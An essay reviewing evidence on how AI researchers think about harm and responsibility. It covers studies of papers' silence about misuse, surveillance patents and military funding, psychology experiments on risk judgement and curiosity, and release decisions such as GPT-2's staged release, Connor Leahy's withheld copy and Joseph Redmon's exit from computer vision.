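Sixty-eight percent of the papers did not mention a societal need, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Ninety-eight percent did not mention possible harm, one paper mentioned it briefly, and one discussed it. Those that did not mention it included papers on face swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images. Most papers praised performance (96%), generalisation to new data or tasks (89%) and efficiency (84%), but none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

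Two people coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 for the values, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm. The agreement on harm is less reassuring than 0.79 suggests, because only two of the 100 papers mentioned harm. An earlier version of the study, in Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), put the share of papers that mentioned no social need at 71% rather than 68%, but the figure for harm was the same. The finding that 98% of papers didn't mention harm is therefore probably about right, although the team would have missed a warning in an appendix.

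It is harder to infer from this omission how researchers see themselves. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely argue in print that machine learning is neutral, so the evidence is mostly what papers leave out. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned harm. Suppose researchers who see themselves as neutral toolmakers wrote 40 of the papers and never mentioned harm. Then 58 of the other 60 papers left it out too. The omission is too common to distinguish researchers who hold this self-image from those who don't.

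Authors had other reasons to leave harm out. Conference papers have strict page limits, and authors write them to win over reviewers. Birhane's team chose to study these papers partly because they show what authors think their community values. They are good evidence of a field's norms, but weaker evidence of how an author privately sees the job. The share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods, and some of those authors may have needed their employer's approval to publish. Others may have seen a danger and kept quiet, like the junior face-swapping researcher whom Deng's team interviewed.

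Conferences now ask authors about social impact, but their guidance offers an easy answer. The NeurIPS checklist states that many papers will be foundational and "not tied to particular applications". In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the authors answered that they did not believe their work had direct societal impacts. That may well be true, since the paper studies the layers inside language models.

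### Larger studies and a field where harm is obvious

Two larger studies from 2025 partly support Birhane's team, though neither repeats its search for harm. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. In computer vision and other AI subfields, authors again stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. But abstracts seldom have room for a warning, and Birhane's team had found that keyword searches miss subtly expressed values.

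Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-coded sentences and applied it to 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Only 12% had a main research question about society, with no clear trend over time. The share was 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. This could be because training affects what people notice, or because people who care about society choose colleagues from those fields. The classifier counts a paper on better medical scans the same as a warning about deepfakes, so a high score needn't mean that the authors thought about misuse. The study also had no conclusion section to analyse for 35% of the papers, and some authors would put a warning there.

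Authors are much more willing to discuss misuse when the harmful use is obvious. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that attack computer systems and found that 57% acknowledged the work was dual use. The same researchers might not mention misuse in a paper on faster training, so whether they discuss it may depend more on their subject than on their self-image.

That study also recorded which countermeasures the papers reported. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, 48% reported none, and 77% reported nothing more concrete than general advice. Concrete countermeasures were more common in these papers than in the rest (23% against 4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about seven papers in the first group and one in the second reported them, so the study was too small to show whether authors who write about misuse do more to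 prevent it.

### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

Birhane and several of the same colleagues next studied what happens to research after publication. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025) links more than 19,000 papers from the main computer-vision conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The study combines a close reading of a small sample with a computer scan of the whole collection, and the two parts support different conclusions.

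For the close reading, the team randomly chose 100 papers from 2010 onwards, each paired with one patent that cited it. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. In the 2023 version, 71% of the papers dealt with human bodies or body parts such as faces, and another 18% with places such as homes, offices and streets. Only 1% dealt solely with something non-human. Because every paper in the sample had a patent citing it, these figures don't describe computer vision as a whole.

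For the computer scan, the team listed words that suggested surveillance. It checked ten patents for each word and dropped words that were often misleading, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. It counted any patent with at least one remaining word as a surveillance patent. Of the papers cited in patents, the share linked to a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold.

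Most of that fivefold rise came from growth in patenting, and the rest came from the higher share of cited papers linked to surveillance. The number of papers cited in patents went from 664 to 2,327, so the number linked to surveillance would have risen three and a half times even if the share had stayed at 50%.

The patent count could overstate use, because companies patent inventions they never build and sometimes cite papers only as background. It could also understate use, because a government can use published research without patenting anything, and the database that linked patents to papers missed about a fifth of the citations.

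The definition of surveillance makes an even bigger difference. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a much narrower definition.

| | Kalluri and colleagues, close reading | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 from one conference, each cited in a patent | About 260,000 in English, from 2015 to 2019 |
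| Method | People read the text and figures | A model identified research tasks from titles and abstracts |
| What counted | Any data about people, including their homes and streets | Six tasks, such as face recognition and crowd counting |
| Share | 90% | 5.5% |

Acharya's team treated "object detection" as a general-purpose task. The team also left out methods such as removing noise from images, which people can use on wedding photos as well as on surveillance footage. It called its count conservative. A face-swapping paper such as *ALADDIN* would count under the broad definition because it deals with faces, but it doesn't involve any of the six tasks.

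The broad definition also covers a system that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian. Luca Soldaini, one of Kalluri's colleagues, defended this in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, saying that such cars film people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. He is right that a safety system can become a surveillance system, but the 90% is then closer to the share of research that could help someone watch people than the share that does. Jathan Sadowski was more convinced. He wrote in a commentary for *Nature* that the study revealed an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies.

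### Calling people "objects"

During the close reading, Kalluri's team noticed that authors often called people "objects". One paper used the word for both human body parts and the things people handle. Another described its task as classifying objects and never mentioned humans in its main text, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". The team gave examples but did not count how often this occurred. Myra Cheng, a member of the team, told 404 Media that the word makes it easier to separate a method from its effects on people.

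Researchers have an ordinary technical reason to say "object detection", which is accurate because the same algorithm can often draw a box around a dog, a bus or a person. Patent writers also have a legal reason to say "object", since a broader word can cover more products. Kalluri told 404 Media that there had been a "concerted effort" to establish in law that "object" could mean a human. A company's lawyer may therefore have chosen the word in a patent, whatever the researchers thought about their responsibilities.

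Some of the team's own evidence also suggests that authors weren't hiding anything. One paper it quotes used the term "moving object" because its "surveillance system" could detect vehicles and animals as well as people. An author trying to conceal surveillance would be unlikely to use the phrase "surveillance system". Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, announced in 2025 that jargon had increasingly hidden surveillance. But the close reading included no papers from before 2010, so it can't show whether jargon has hidden more since the 1990s. The team's analysis of titles suggests the opposite, since words such as "shape" and "edge" gave way to "person" and "action".

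An accurate word can still affect how people think. As with "just math" in the disputes over cryptography, an author may choose an abstract description for good reasons and then find it easier to forget the people involved. Authors may write "objects" because a method is general, but that wouldn't explain the choice if they regularly used the word for systems that work only on people, such as pedestrian detectors. Researchers could test the word's effect by giving engineers two versions of the same abstract, one about "objects" and one about "people", and asking how likely misuse is.

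### "Basic research" for the battlefield

Military funders have more reason than conference authors to be explicit about use. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 US Department of Defense documents from 2007 to 2023 that invited research proposals. They used search tools and topic modelling, which groups texts by vocabulary, to choose which documents to read closely. They did not try to measure how common each kind of wording was.

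In the quoted calls for research, officials described the work as basic while also naming a military use. A 2024 fellowship call asked for "blue sky" research without specific applications in mind, but required it to be relevant to long-term national security. It suggested that studies of neural activity could help connect soldiers with AI agents. In another call, for research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, the army mentioned "field artillery targeting".

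Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because they can think of their work as unconnected to killing. For example, the computer science school at Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, distinguished weapons research from other military research. It did not count Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as weapons research because the university hadn't fitted any weapons to it.

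The funding calls only show what officials wrote, though, and the paper says it aims less to attribute intent than to trace how military problems become research problems. Some applicants may support the armed forces and need no excuse. Others may regard the military language as a formality, since officials have to justify their budgets and professors have to win grants. But anyone who answered the lidar call would find it hard to claim that they couldn't have foreseen artillery targeting. If such a researcher still felt no responsibility, it would more likely be because they thought the military was responsible than because they had failed to see the danger.

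A stronger test would compare what the same researchers write for different readers. In 2010, for example, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA asked for a camera that could carry out "surveillance in operational missions" and recognise events such as a person leaving a building. A team could truthfully describe the same work to a conference as action recognition. If its grant proposal discussed surveillance and its paper did not, ignorance couldn't explain the omission. The team might have been following the conventions of each kind of document, or it might have wanted colleagues to see the work as neutral. Interviews could help show which, especially if the researchers had both texts in front of them.

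## Experiments on curiosity, risk judgement and ethical decisions

A limited search found no experiment that directly tests whether the toolmaker self-image changes a release decision. An experiment that reminded only some researchers of the toolmaker role would need nearly 400 people in each group, far more than took part in Field's reading test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share favouring release. Existing experiments test narrower questions, such as whether the word "tool" changes whom people hold responsible. Few of their participants worked on AI, and none was deciding whether to release a real model.

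### What people infer from the word "tool"

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500. None of the money went to Robbie Barrat, a young artist whose code had apparently been reused by Obvious, the Paris art collective that selected and printed the image and received the full amount. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a similar story to test how descriptions of AI affect people's judgements.

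About 320 people read the story. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist. The work then either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. People who read the tool version held the artist more responsible, and held the technologist who created the learning algorithm less responsible. Both differences were modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary).

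This is direct evidence that calling an AI a tool can move responsibility from its maker to its user. The effect was similar whether people were sharing out an award or a fine, so a maker who avoids blame by calling a model a tool should also expect less credit. That trade-off may not always hold, though. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, participants gave users more credit for good results if the model had learned from the user's own earlier work, but mostly did not blame them more for harmful results. The experiment did not cover the model's makers.

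The two versions of the art story differed in more than one word. The tool version put a human artist at the centre, so readers may have been responding to how much the artist seemed to do. The readers were also judging strangers, whereas a researcher who calls their own model a tool has a personal interest in who is held responsible. Feeling less responsible also wouldn't necessarily make that researcher release more.

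### Why benefits can make a technology seem safer

People tend to think that more useful technologies are less dangerous, although many useful technologies are dangerous. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both usefulness and danger by their general good or bad feeling about a technology.

To test this, they gave 213 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Among those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't mentioned any benefits. Individual answers were less consistent. The texts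 moved the intended rating in the right direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment online with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each text changed ratings of the quality it did not discuss.

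| What the text described | Rating it did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---:|
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

Reading about high benefits made the technologies seem safer, but reading about low benefits did not make them seem more dangerous. If AI researchers react the same way, one who thinks of a model as a general tool with many good uses may see less danger in it than a colleague who thinks about one use at a time.

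This could lead a team to count the benefits twice. In the earlier case, releasing an unsafe model would do nine times as much harm as withholding a safe one, so the limit for release is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. If the team learns that the benefits are twice as large as it thought, the limit rises to about 18%. A team that puts the danger at 20% should still wait. But if this news also makes the model seem safer, and the team lowers its estimate to 15%, it will release the model.

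Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reasoning instead. For example, a reader might infer that an industry that supplies a lot of electricity has learned to do so safely. AI researchers also know much more about their models than the participants knew about food preservatives, so one paragraph is less likely to change their minds.

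In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities. The link between the two ratings was somewhat stronger for students who had to give each answer within about five seconds, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Researchers usually have longer to decide on a release, sometimes weeks, which should weaken the effect unless the team is rushing to publish before a rival.

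### Curiosity and the risks people accept

Researchers may also see a danger clearly and go ahead because they want to know what will happen, as Oppenheimer and Hinton suggested about their own work. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested a much smaller version of this temptation in *The Pandora Effect* (2016).

The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes an experiment in which researchers left 54 college students waiting in a room with ten pens, some of which gave an electric shock. Half of the students could tell from coloured stickers which five pens would shock them, and they clicked about one harmless pen and two that gave shocks. The other students knew only that some of the pens had batteries, and they clicked about five pens.

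The extra pain was probably small. If half of the unmarked pens worked, five clicks would mean two or three shocks instead of two. The students who knew which pens gave shocks also preferred those pens, so they may have been bored or wondering what a shock felt like. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes similar experiments in which people could shock themselves while they sat and thought. Many said afterwards that they had been curious, but they showed no clear preference for shocks of unpredictable strength, and most tried every kind on offer.

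Hsee and Ruan found the same pattern with unpleasant sounds. Students clicked about 39 of 48 buttons when most of the buttons might play either running water or nails on a chalkboard, and about 28 when most had labels saying which sound they would play. In an online experiment with hidden pictures of insects, people looked at fewer pictures if they first had to predict how they would feel. An AI team might also be less driven by curiosity if it wrote down the likely consequences before it trained a model, but it would have to predict harm to other people rather than its own feelings.

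In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asked whether scientists who learn to manipulate the human genome or develop new weapons might be satisfying their curiosity without enough attention to the risks. The experiments leave that question open, because the participants were students and internet users, who had no expertise and no career at stake.

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) looked at whether curious people misjudge a risk or simply accept it. They recruited groups of 32, 29 and 61 people, mostly young women, through the University of Reading. Participants watched magic tricks or, in part of the largest group, read trivia questions. They rated how much they wanted to know each answer, then saw a wheel showing their odds in a gamble. If they chose to gamble, they might learn the answer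 by winning, but could expect a longer electric shock at the end if they lost. They wore electrodes throughout, though the researchers never delivered the shocks.

The more curious people were, the more often they gambled, even after the researchers allowed for the odds. The group of 29 also estimated their own chances of winning and losing, and curiosity made no detectable difference to those estimates. They seem to have understood the danger and accepted it to find out how a magic trick worked. This supports the idea that a scientist can be reckless while understanding the risks. However, the wheel showed participants the odds, which left little room for misjudgement, and nobody can show a team the exact odds that a criminal will misuse its model.

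The participants in these experiments risked only their own discomfort, whereas a team that releases a model mostly puts others at risk. The team might be more careful with other people's safety, or less careful because its members wouldn't feel the harm themselves. As with the physicists of 1939, curiosity explains building something risky better than it explains publishing it, unless the team mainly wants to see what the public will do with a model.

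### A code of ethics and a remembered scandal

Professional codes are supposed to improve decisions by reminding people of their duties. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, has this effect.

The researchers recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course, who received extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full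 text.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes about dilemmas such as how much user data to collect or whether to take company code home to finish it. The researchers based most of the vignettes on questions that developers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

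The experiment compared a detailed reminder about ethics with a brief one, because the comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered. Of the 168 participants, 159 already thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success. The result therefore doesn't show that codes never work.

The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. On a question that divided the professionals evenly, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed about 27 answers in every 100. On the vignette about a developer's responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

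McNamara and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington that is closer to self-image. Harrington found that codes of conduct had little effect on whether information-systems employees misused computers, for example by writing viruses, and that denial of responsibility had a larger effect. She measured this denial as a personal tendency, so people who had it may have differed in other ways too. The employees were also considering obvious wrongdoing of their own, whereas a neutral toolmaker expects other people to commit any wrongdoing.

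One vignette in the ACM experiment resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 students mentioned Volkswagen. None of these 19 had been willing to write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 students had. A gap this large would be unlikely if recognising the story made no difference (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their choices resembled notorious cases.

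The evidence for this is weak, because nobody chose at random which students would know about Volkswagen. Students who already disapproved of cheating may have been more likely to follow the scandal, or to mention it after refusing to write the software. If just two of the 19 had agreed to write it, the difference would no longer have been significant. The professionals' answers can't resolve this either, because only one of the 105 mentioned Volkswagen, although 42 would have written the software.

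Even if remembering the scandal did change the students' answers, they may have been thinking about the company's punishment rather than the people who breathed the exhaust. Volkswagen had paid about $30 billion by 2017. AI researchers who publish a model that strangers misuse rarely face a comparable penalty, so a similar story might affect them less. The students were also answering hypothetically and gave up nothing, unlike a researcher who delays a real release.

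### Showing researchers what has gone wrong before

General warnings may have little effect on people who can't connect them with their own work. Field's short readings about the dangers of AI, for example, didn't measurably change opinions. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tried giving researchers concrete examples instead, through Blip, a website that uses a language model to find and summarise harms that technology magazines have reported. The team checked 50 of its summaries and found that 42 were accurate.

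In the first test, nine computer scientists, seven of them doctoral students, listed harms in their own field (social media, voice assistants or virtual reality). On average, they named 6.11 harms from memory, added 3.88 by searching the web and added another 7.00 by using Blip. One lost track of time while browsing the site, and another called it "addictive", so curiosity can also draw people towards learning about harm.

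All participants used the three methods in the same order and switched when they ran out of ideas. This makes Blip's contribution more impressive, because they had already given the easy examples. But they spent longer on Blip than on the web search, about 10.5 minutes compared with 8.2, and no comparison group searched the web again instead of using Blip. The team recruited volunteers through personal connections and Slack channels, and two of them already worked on ethics-related topics. Researchers with less interest in the subject might not have spent ten minutes on the site.

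In a second test, six computer scientists used Blip to look for harms relevant to their current projects. Each found several, in less than 15 minutes on average, and could act on some immediately. As with the form that Deng and colleagues tried, the researchers noticed harms once somebody asked them to look.

Blip's tests counted how many harms people listed, not how likely or serious they thought those harms were. Someone could list 17 harms and consider them all unlikely. The site is also better suited to familiar products than to new capabilities, because journalists can only report harm that has already happened or that somebody has predicted. Neither test checked whether the researchers later changed what they released.

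Few evaluations of responsible AI tools look at decisions. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including checklists, guides and software for testing fairness. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of whether people found a tool easy to use. Berman and colleagues, who have built such tools themselves, want developers to test whether the tools work, as education researchers do with a new curriculum. For example, if a company adopted a form for documenting its datasets to prevent misuse, researchers would check whether the form had reduced misuse.

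## Reports of particular release decisions, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs, and the result was often convincing after a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or produce spam. OpenAI released a paper, some of the code and a model with 117 million parameters, compared with the full model's 1.5 billion. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

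### How OpenAI decided, and who disagreed

Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructs the decision from 42 interviews with people in AI research, including several at OpenAI. One senior member of OpenAI told him that colleagues became worried while playing with the model, and that some asked the company not to release it before the November 2018 US elections. A month or two after the elections, the senior member was generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on his laptop in an airport, and was startled by how good the output had become.

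The staff had reasons for holding back GPT-2 besides fear of the model itself. They wanted researchers to get used to withholding work before anyone built something more dangerous, and the senior member called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". They also expected Google to release similar models in the usual way, and wanted to influence the discussion before it did. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications.

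OpenAI saw its role as almost the opposite of a neutral toolmaker's. It assumed that a laboratory could influence its work's effects on society by choosing what to publish and when, and that it should watch for misuse and adjust. Many researchers objected. Some suspected a publicity stunt, because OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance and was raising money from investors. Others thought it had broken scientific norms.

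Several of the critics Shevlane interviewed talked like neutral toolmakers. A professor who also worked for a large technology company said that a person could stab someone in the eye with a pen, and argued that a bomb is no better suited to misuse because the effects of both depend on society. A doctoral student in Europe said researchers provide tools and "what people do with these tools is very much up to them".

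Two other interviewees favoured publishing for very different reasons. Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large industry laboratory what they would do with a model they believed was harmful on balance. The researcher couldn't think of such a case, because they saw knowledge as a net good. That belief seems to have made danger hard to imagine. A doctoral student in Canada said "everything I do is going to be pretty harmful", but carried on because of the inevitability argument that somebody else would do it otherwise. Neither was deciding what to do with GPT-2, so their answers don't show how they would have behaved in OpenAI's place.

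### Nine months of copies

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. Solaiman (2019) explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits. But the plan depended on what other people did during those pauses.

| 2019 | Largest GPT-2 model OpenAI had published | What others did |
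|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
| May | 345 million | A team in Seattle announced Grover, a similar model for writing fake news, and published its training code |
| June | 345 million | The student Connor Leahy planned to publish a copy of the full GPT-2, then changed his mind |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University published a copy of the full model |
| September | 774 million | Salesforce published a slightly larger model, and the Seattle team published the largest Grover |
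| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | |

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers can't build defences against a model they can't study. His team had also trained models to detect Grover's output. He seemed relaxed about publishing the largest version, but first gave it only to researchers who emailed him, partly because an open release might "rub people the wrong way". He had heard that some colleagues considered such models dangerous, and their opinion delayed a release that he personally thought was safe. He checked applicants only lightly, by searching for their names on Google.

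The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access to it. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could copy the model, many other people could too. This is better evidence for the inevitability argument than most researchers offer, because Gokaslan and Cohen had done the work and could say how hard it was. It shows that others could have published a copy, but not that they would have. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model.

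Before publishing, Salesforce, a business software company, sought advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and campaign groups. Salesforce's researchers wrote that the partnership's experts drew on "a broad set of values from across society". Shevlane found that the partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions without consulting the member organisations, and had not recommended release. Salesforce answered the questions but kept its answers confidential. In a separate paper, some of the same researchers argued that scientists can't be expected to restrain themselves, and that a model's effects depend mostly on what happens after it leaves the laboratory. Shevlane points out that it is circular for researchers to justify a release by saying that people like them can't hold back.

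Everyone in the table who trained a copy of GPT-2 or a model like it used Google's cloud computing service, and Leahy and the Brown students got their computing free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google had a commercial reason to be generous, because its chips were for a while the easiest to train such models on, and published projects advertised this. Google didn't make any of the decisions to publish, but its interest in selling computing made OpenAI's restriction harder to sustain.

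### What OpenAI learned about misuse

In August, OpenAI became more cautious because its partners at Cornell University had found that people judged GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones from the *New York Times* (72% against 83% in one group). By November it had a reason to be less cautious, because readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then in a set of 10,000 posts of which 100 were machine-written, it would catch 95 of those 100 but also flag 495 posts written by people.

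When OpenAI published the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it where OpenAI couldn't see. The staged release can't fully explain the lack of strong evidence, because anyone had been able to download an equivalent model since August. OpenAI said publicly that it was completing its original plan. The senior member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

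Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out years later. He hadn't predicted the most disruptive use, which was people generating low-grade content to make money online. He thinks the team was wrong to ask what an evil OpenAI would do, because most people who misuse AI need something very easy to use. This agrees with what Ovadya and Whittlestone noticed about face-editing tools.

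Clark also suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because they would have had no wish to prove the company wrong. The Brown students' account partly supports him. But the number of copies is a poor measure of harm, since a full release in February would have given everybody the original. He argues too that no laboratory could have kept such models scarce for long, because by his rough estimate the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later. That is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a weaker one against a nine-month delay.

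### Why Connor Leahy withheld a model he thought was harmless

Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used this kind of model before, spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2. In June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy did not call the model a neutral tool. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, that he distrusted authority, and that he saw himself as a "curious hacker" who found forbidden things more enticing. He said OpenAI's refusal had given GPT-2 a mystique that made copying it "much cooler". Hsee and Ruan's students clicked on pens that might shock them out of similar curiosity, though building the model would have satisfied most of Leahy's.

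Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers then talked to Leahy for about an hour. He took the danger more seriously after they told him more about how governments might use such a model for disinformation, but he still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose work on advanced AI he admired. Shlegeris didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm. He argued that someone would eventually build a really dangerous system, and that by then laboratories would need to be able to take their time without other people undercutting them. Leahy agreed at once. He said the usual rule among researchers was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem.

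By the time Leahy announced his decision not to publish, he also knew that his copy was bad. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports that on one standard test OpenAI's model had a perplexity of 8.63, meaning it was about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among nine equally likely words. His copy's perplexity was 109.47. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already published, although he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one. He later wrote that discovering how bad the copy was had, if anything, tempted him to publish it after all.

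Leahy came to think the model was less dangerous, yet he dropped his plan to publish it. Few cases separate a researcher's estimate of the danger from the release decision so clearly. Leahy said he wanted to cooperate with other researchers, and the timing fits, since he changed his mind after a discussion of norms and had not done so after one about misuse. He may also have had less flattering reasons. He gave up little by withholding a model that didn't work well, and people he admired had just taken him seriously. The second reason is less convincing because those people included the OpenAI staff, who had failed to persuade him.

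Leahy's restraint didn't become a permanent policy. He went on to co-found EleutherAI, which built open versions of large language models, including GPT-J. He later founded an AI safety company and now works for ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, according to the biography *Connor Leahy*. Any one of these periods alone would give a misleading idea of how he sees the release of AI models.

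### Joseph Redmon stops, and others continue

Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO ("You Only Look Once") as a graduate student at the University of Washington, gave up a line of research altogether. YOLO is a fast and very popular system for finding objects in images and video. Redmon was already uneasy in 2018, when he ended his paper on the third version with a sarcastic passage about who would use it. In the passage, which Clark (2018) quotes in *Import AI 88*, he noted that many people in the field worked at Google and Facebook, so "at least we know the technology is in good hands". He then mentioned the other big funder, the military. According to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he thought researchers had a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and find ways to reduce it.

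In February 2020 Redmon said on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. A leading conference had just begun to ask authors for impact statements, and Roger Grosse, a professor in Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its social effects. Redmon gave his own work as an example. He had loved it, he wrote, but the military uses and the threat to privacy "became impossible to ignore". Grosse thought that predicting the effects of AI was hard and should therefore be done by specialists. Redmon replied that this was a really bad argument for researchers not having to think about those effects.

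Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) also quotes Redmon as embarrassed that he had once believed "science was apolitical and research objectively moral and good". This belief relieves a researcher of the same worries as the neutral toolmaker self-image, though it treats research as good rather than neutral. Redmon seems to have given up the belief before he gave up the work, but the order is uncertain. On his website, he describes leaving AI research after the third version of YOLO, and he lists no computer-vision papers between 2018 and 2026. He may have stopped long before he explained why, and people often find it easier to see a job's faults after they have left it.

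Three other developers released a fourth version of YOLO that April, after Redmon had left, and he had no way to withdraw the first three. The inevitability argument was right about the next release. But Redmon thought that researchers wouldn't develop facial recognition if enough of them considered the risks, and one person's departure can't test that. Some colleagues suggested he should have stayed and used his reputation to raise awareness, or moved to medical images. He eventually did something similar by returning to image analysis for users he chose. He now works at the research institute Ai2 on AI for environmental and humanitarian groups that study images of the Earth.

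### A drug company that had never thought about weapons

Redmon saw the danger for years before he announced that he had quit, but Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins hadn't seen it at all. They used AI to look for new medicines at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about how people could misuse such methods. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote with two colleagues in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

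"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" reports that the researchers had been vaguely aware of other scientists' security concerns but thought these didn't apply to people who worked on computers. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins hadn't alarmed them. To prepare for a conference, they ran a computer exercise to see whether their technology could be misused. The results frightened them, and they published a warning to their field but withheld the exercise's output.

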